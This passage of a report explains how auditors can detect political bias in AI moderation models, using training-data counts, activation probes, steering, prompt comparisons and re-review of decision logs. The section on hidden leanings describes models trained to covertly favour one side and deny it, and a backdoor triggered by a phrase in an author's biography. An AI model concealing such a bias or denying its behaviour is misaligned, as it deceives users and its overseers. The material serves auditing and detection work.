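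Recruiting moderators is the hard part, although at least one outsourcing firm has cooperated with researchers, in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. Volunteers who know they are in a study may also be more careful than they are near the end of a shift. An operator could avoid this by mixing the pairs into its reviewers' normal queue, which no outsider can do.

The auditor should report how much individual moderators vary, as well as their average. If the average gap is 6 points and the standard deviation is 10, about a quarter of the moderators would be harder on attacks on Republicans, even though the average gap is in the other direction.

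## What access to training data, internal workings and decision logs adds

Question-and-answer tests can show that a model flags more attacks on one party than on the other, but they seldom show why. An auditor with more access can look for the cause in the training data, the model's internal activity or the operator's instructions. With a platform's logs, the auditor can also check decisions about real posts.

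### Counting what went into training

Ceron and colleagues' count of political documents shows how to audit training data. They drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from the larger datasets, excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, and used language models to classify the rest as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. For each of eight issues, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided the result by the total of the two. With 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against, the score would be 0.5.

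Small sorting errors can distort such a count, because about 94% of the documents are neutral. In OLMo 3's main dataset, the models found 18,196 left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning documents, a ratio of 1.8. If they had mistaken 1% of the neutral documents for left-leaning and another 1% for right-leaning, about 4,450 documents in each group would be errors, and the ratio among the rest would be 2.4. An auditor should have people check a random sample from all three groups before relying on the ratio.

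A single ratio also hides differences between subjects. Left-leaning documents more often covered minority rights and renewable energy, while right-leaning ones more often covered taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A model could therefore have been trained mostly on one side's arguments on one issue and mostly on the other side's on another.

The auditor should ask for the politics of the raters who labelled the data, their instructions and each rater's labels, not only the majority label. The auditor can then reweight the individual labels so that Democrats and Republicans count equally. In the earlier invented example, where 66% of the raters were Democrats, this would remove the gap in how insults to the two parties are treated. If the developer never asked raters about their politics, a new, politically balanced panel can relabel a sample.

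Politically skewed training data doesn't prove that a model's decisions are skewed, or show which way they would lean. A large amount of left-wing text probably contains many insults aimed at the right. A model trained on it might learn to classify those insults as abuse and flag more of them, or to treat them as normal language and flag fewer. Later training or a precise rule could also cancel the effect. The surest check is to retrain the model on different text, as Feng and colleagues did with RoBERTa, and see whether its decisions change.

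Few developers let outsiders even count what is in their training data. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, criticizes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 for describing its training data only in broad terms, such as public internet text and material from partners and users. Hickok argues that outsiders can't tell from this whether the sources were politically lopsided.

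### Reading politics from a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get one score. Researchers choose the weights so that the score predicts something they already know, such as the political party of the text's author.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models to write statements in the names of 552 American politicians and trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians left out of training, the best probe in each model produced a ranking that correlated with the real one at about 0.85. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 in Llama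 2, so they had picked up something more general than a list of politicians.

A model can hold more information about an author's politics than its answers show. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the author's party for 64.4% of the tweets when asked. A probe on the same model's activations scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but if the probe's scores roughly follow bell curves, it would identify the party correctly for about 85% of the tweets. An auditor who only asked a moderation model to guess users' politics could therefore underestimate how much political information its activations contain. Ordinary users write less partisan posts than members of Congress, so their politics would probably be harder to detect.

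### Steering a model to see whether its decisions change

A probe can show that a model's activations contain political information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers steer the model by pushing its activations toward the political left or right along the direction the probe found, and see whether its decisions change.

In the master's thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) did this with three open models. Zhang asked each model whether each of 240 statements was biased in a liberal or conservative direction, at seven steering strengths from far left to far right. GPT-4o mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers, on subjects such as abortion and aid to Ukraine. The table shows the correlation between steering to the right and calling statements liberal, by the number of attention heads (small components within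 the layers) Zhang changed.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | −0.35 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.88 | −0.43 | 0.55 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

The signs here are the reverse of Zhang's, so a positive figure means that a model steered to the left called more statements conservative. Llama 2 did this consistently, as if its political centre had moved left. With only seven steering strengths, a correlation weaker than about 0.75 could easily be chance. The ten correlations stronger than that all have the same sign within each model, but Llama 3.1 moved in the opposite direction from the other two models. An auditor who finds a left-right direction inside a model therefore can't assume which way it affects the model's judgments.

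The models had no rule to apply and no posts to remove, so Zhang didn't test moderation. The correlations measure how consistently the labels moved, not how far. In another of Zhang's tasks, the strongest steering produced incoherent text, and models told to vote as liberals chose Joe Biden however Zhang steered them. An effect on one kind of decision may therefore not carry over to another.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, studied models making decisions about people, a task closer to moderation. They compared testing for bias by changing the text with testing for it by changing the models' activations. In a simulated criminal case, Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Steering its activations along a racial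 direction produced a difference of about 20 points.

That seems to show a bias that ordinary tests miss, but the estimate was unstable. It fell from 20 points to 5 when the researchers derived the racial direction from a different dataset. When they stated the speaker's race in the text, the model convicted Black speakers about 15 points less often than white ones. An auditor using this method on a moderation model should derive the political direction from several datasets, because a direction learned from one party's angrier tweets might partly represent anger, which a moderator may legitimately consider.

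Steering also doesn't reliably remove a lean. After Tam deleted the partisan direction from Llama 3.1's activations, some completions still leaned left, and one called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Models may represent politics along more than one direction, and Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up distinct political concepts.

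### Looking for a lean that someone has hidden

A developer could also train a model to favour one side and to deny doing so. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

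The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which needed no access to activations. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model had to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40% to 47% on one group of models that were easier to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

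*AI Integrity*, a 2026 report on hidden loyalties, argues by contrast that tests without access to a model's weights are unlikely to find even basic backdoors. It recommends combining tests of the model's internals with audits of the training data. The two positions are compatible if the hidden behaviour has a rare trigger. Varied questions can reveal a general preference for Russia, but they would probably miss a moderation model that spares one party's posts only when the author's biography contains a particular phrase.

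### Removing the operator's instructions

An auditor who can see and change the whole prompt can use a simpler test to distinguish bias added by the operator from bias left by training. The auditor runs the same matched pairs of posts through the same model twice, once with the operator's policy and once with a plain policy that covers the same kinds of violation. Deleting the policy is less informative, because the model then has to supply its own rule.

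Running both policies through another developer's model helps locate the cause. The invented figures below show how much more often each model flags attacks on Democrats than attacks on Republicans, in percentage points.

| | Operator's policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's model | 12 | 4 |
| Another developer's model | 3 | 2 |

The policy widens the gap from 4 points to 12 in the operator's model but adds only 1 point in the other model, so a slant in the policy alone doesn't explain the increase. The policy may contain a vague term, such as "extremist", that the operator's model applies in the Democrats' favour. The auditor can look for the term by deleting one sentence of the policy at a time, as xAI did when it traced Grok's behaviour to three instructions.

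Since small changes in wording can alter decisions, the auditor should write several plain policies and average the results. The auditor should also compare policies at equal overall flag rates, because a stricter policy can widen the gap between political groups without favouring any of them. If the model's vendor adds a hidden prompt, it will affect the results under every policy tested, and its effect will look like a result of training.

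### Judging logged decisions again

Decision logs show how a whole system treated real posts, including any human reviewers. Ideally they also record whether a person or a model made each decision, which the studies of YouTube and Twitter couldn't establish. An auditor can have people judge a sample again without knowing what the platform decided:

1. Draw random samples of removed and kept posts from each political side over the same period.
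2. Have one team record each author's side and then strip out names, biographies and party labels. A separate team should run the review.
3. Mix the removed and kept posts together.
4. Give equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing reviewers the rule that was in force at the time, along with the rest of the conversation.
5. Scale the results up to the full log.

The politics of a post about abortion are visible even when the author is hidden, so the panels still need to be balanced. Here is an invented result from samples of 1,000 removed and 1,000 kept posts on each side.

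| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the log | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Removed | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Removed posts judged harmless | 10% | 20% |
| Kept posts judged to break the rule | 2% | 1% |
| Estimated violations | 18,800 | 16,850 |
| Share of violations removed | 48% | 71% |
| Share of harmless posts removed | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The platform removed more right-wing posts even though the left broke the rule slightly more often. An auditor who saw only the removed posts would have learned that more right-wing posts were wrongly removed, but not that more left-wing violations stayed up. However, the 2% and 1% come from 20 and 10 posts, so the difference could be chance. The auditor would need several thousand kept posts from each side to be confident that the difference is real.

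Appeal outcomes can mislead an audit, even though the platform has already reviewed each case, because users choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform treats both sides identically, with 1,000 wrongful and 9,000 correct removals each. Left-wing users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the correct ones, while right-wing users appeal 40% and 20%. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it restores 200 left-wing posts and 400 right-wing ones, so the right seems to suffer twice as many mistakes. But 53% of the left's appeals succeed, compared with 18% of the right's, which makes the left seem worse treated. Both differences arise from users' appeal rates, not from bias in the platform's decisions. Appeals against removals also can't reveal violations that stayed up.

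### Who can get access

Outsiders have sometimes depended on leaks. York and McSherry (2026) note in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revealed an error figure for Meta's terrorism filters.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers two legal routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines. The first covers public data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers who used this route in its first year faced stalled requests, inconsistent forms and poor data. The second covers internal data, which an audit of decision logs would need, and opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

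To use the internal route, researchers must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). Those risks include harm to free expression and elections, so a study of political bias in moderation should qualify. Researchers outside the EU can apply too. National regulators vet the applications, and Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

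By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). A search found no later figures. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

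The EU's public database of moderation decisions is much easier to use. Platforms must send it a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose, including the ground for the decision and whether automation was involved. But the database doesn't contain the posts themselves, their authors' politics or the posts that platforms left up. A researcher can use it to track how much a platform automates, but not to calculate how many posts from the left and the right were wrongly removed.

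The US federal government has used its buying power instead. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the memo that implements it, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), agencies must request basic documents, such as model cards and acceptable use policies. They may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. They should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the memo as in force until 11 December 2027.

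These rules do little to help an auditor of content moderation. They cover models that agencies buy, not those that platforms use on the public's posts, and vendors give the information to the agency rather than to researchers. Hickok adds that vendors may evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. The memo's specific ban is on partisan judgments that developers encode intentionally, but much of the lean researchers have measured may come from training data that nobody chose for its politics.

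### Privacy, trade secrets and government pressure

Logs contain posts that people may have deleted or never meant to reach a wide audience. An audit of political bias also links these posts to their writers' politics, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community, reports that EU regulators say access must come with appropriate safeguards for personal data. To reduce the privacy risk, the auditor can have one team record writers' politics and another review the posts, and can publish totals without any posts. Reviewers may still recognise rare posts.

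Companies also have legitimate secrets. Published filters help spammers evade them, and copied weights can be very valuable to a competitor. Article 40 lets platforms ask regulators to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. These risks are a strong reason not to publish filters or weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised access. An auditor can have probes and test posts run on the company's own machines and take away only the scores, provided someone independent confirms that the company tested the model it actually uses.

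Government pressure is harder to guard against, because the body demanding access may have its own view of what counts as neutral. Under the American memo, an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, which gives vendors a reason to please whichever party is in power. Hickok argues that enforcement is already uneven, because the administration has expanded its use of Grok despite complaints from civil society groups that the model is neither objective nor neutral. Officials with access to moderation logs could also find out who had criticised them. It is safer for independent researchers to hold the data and for bipartisan panels to decide which removals were mistakes.
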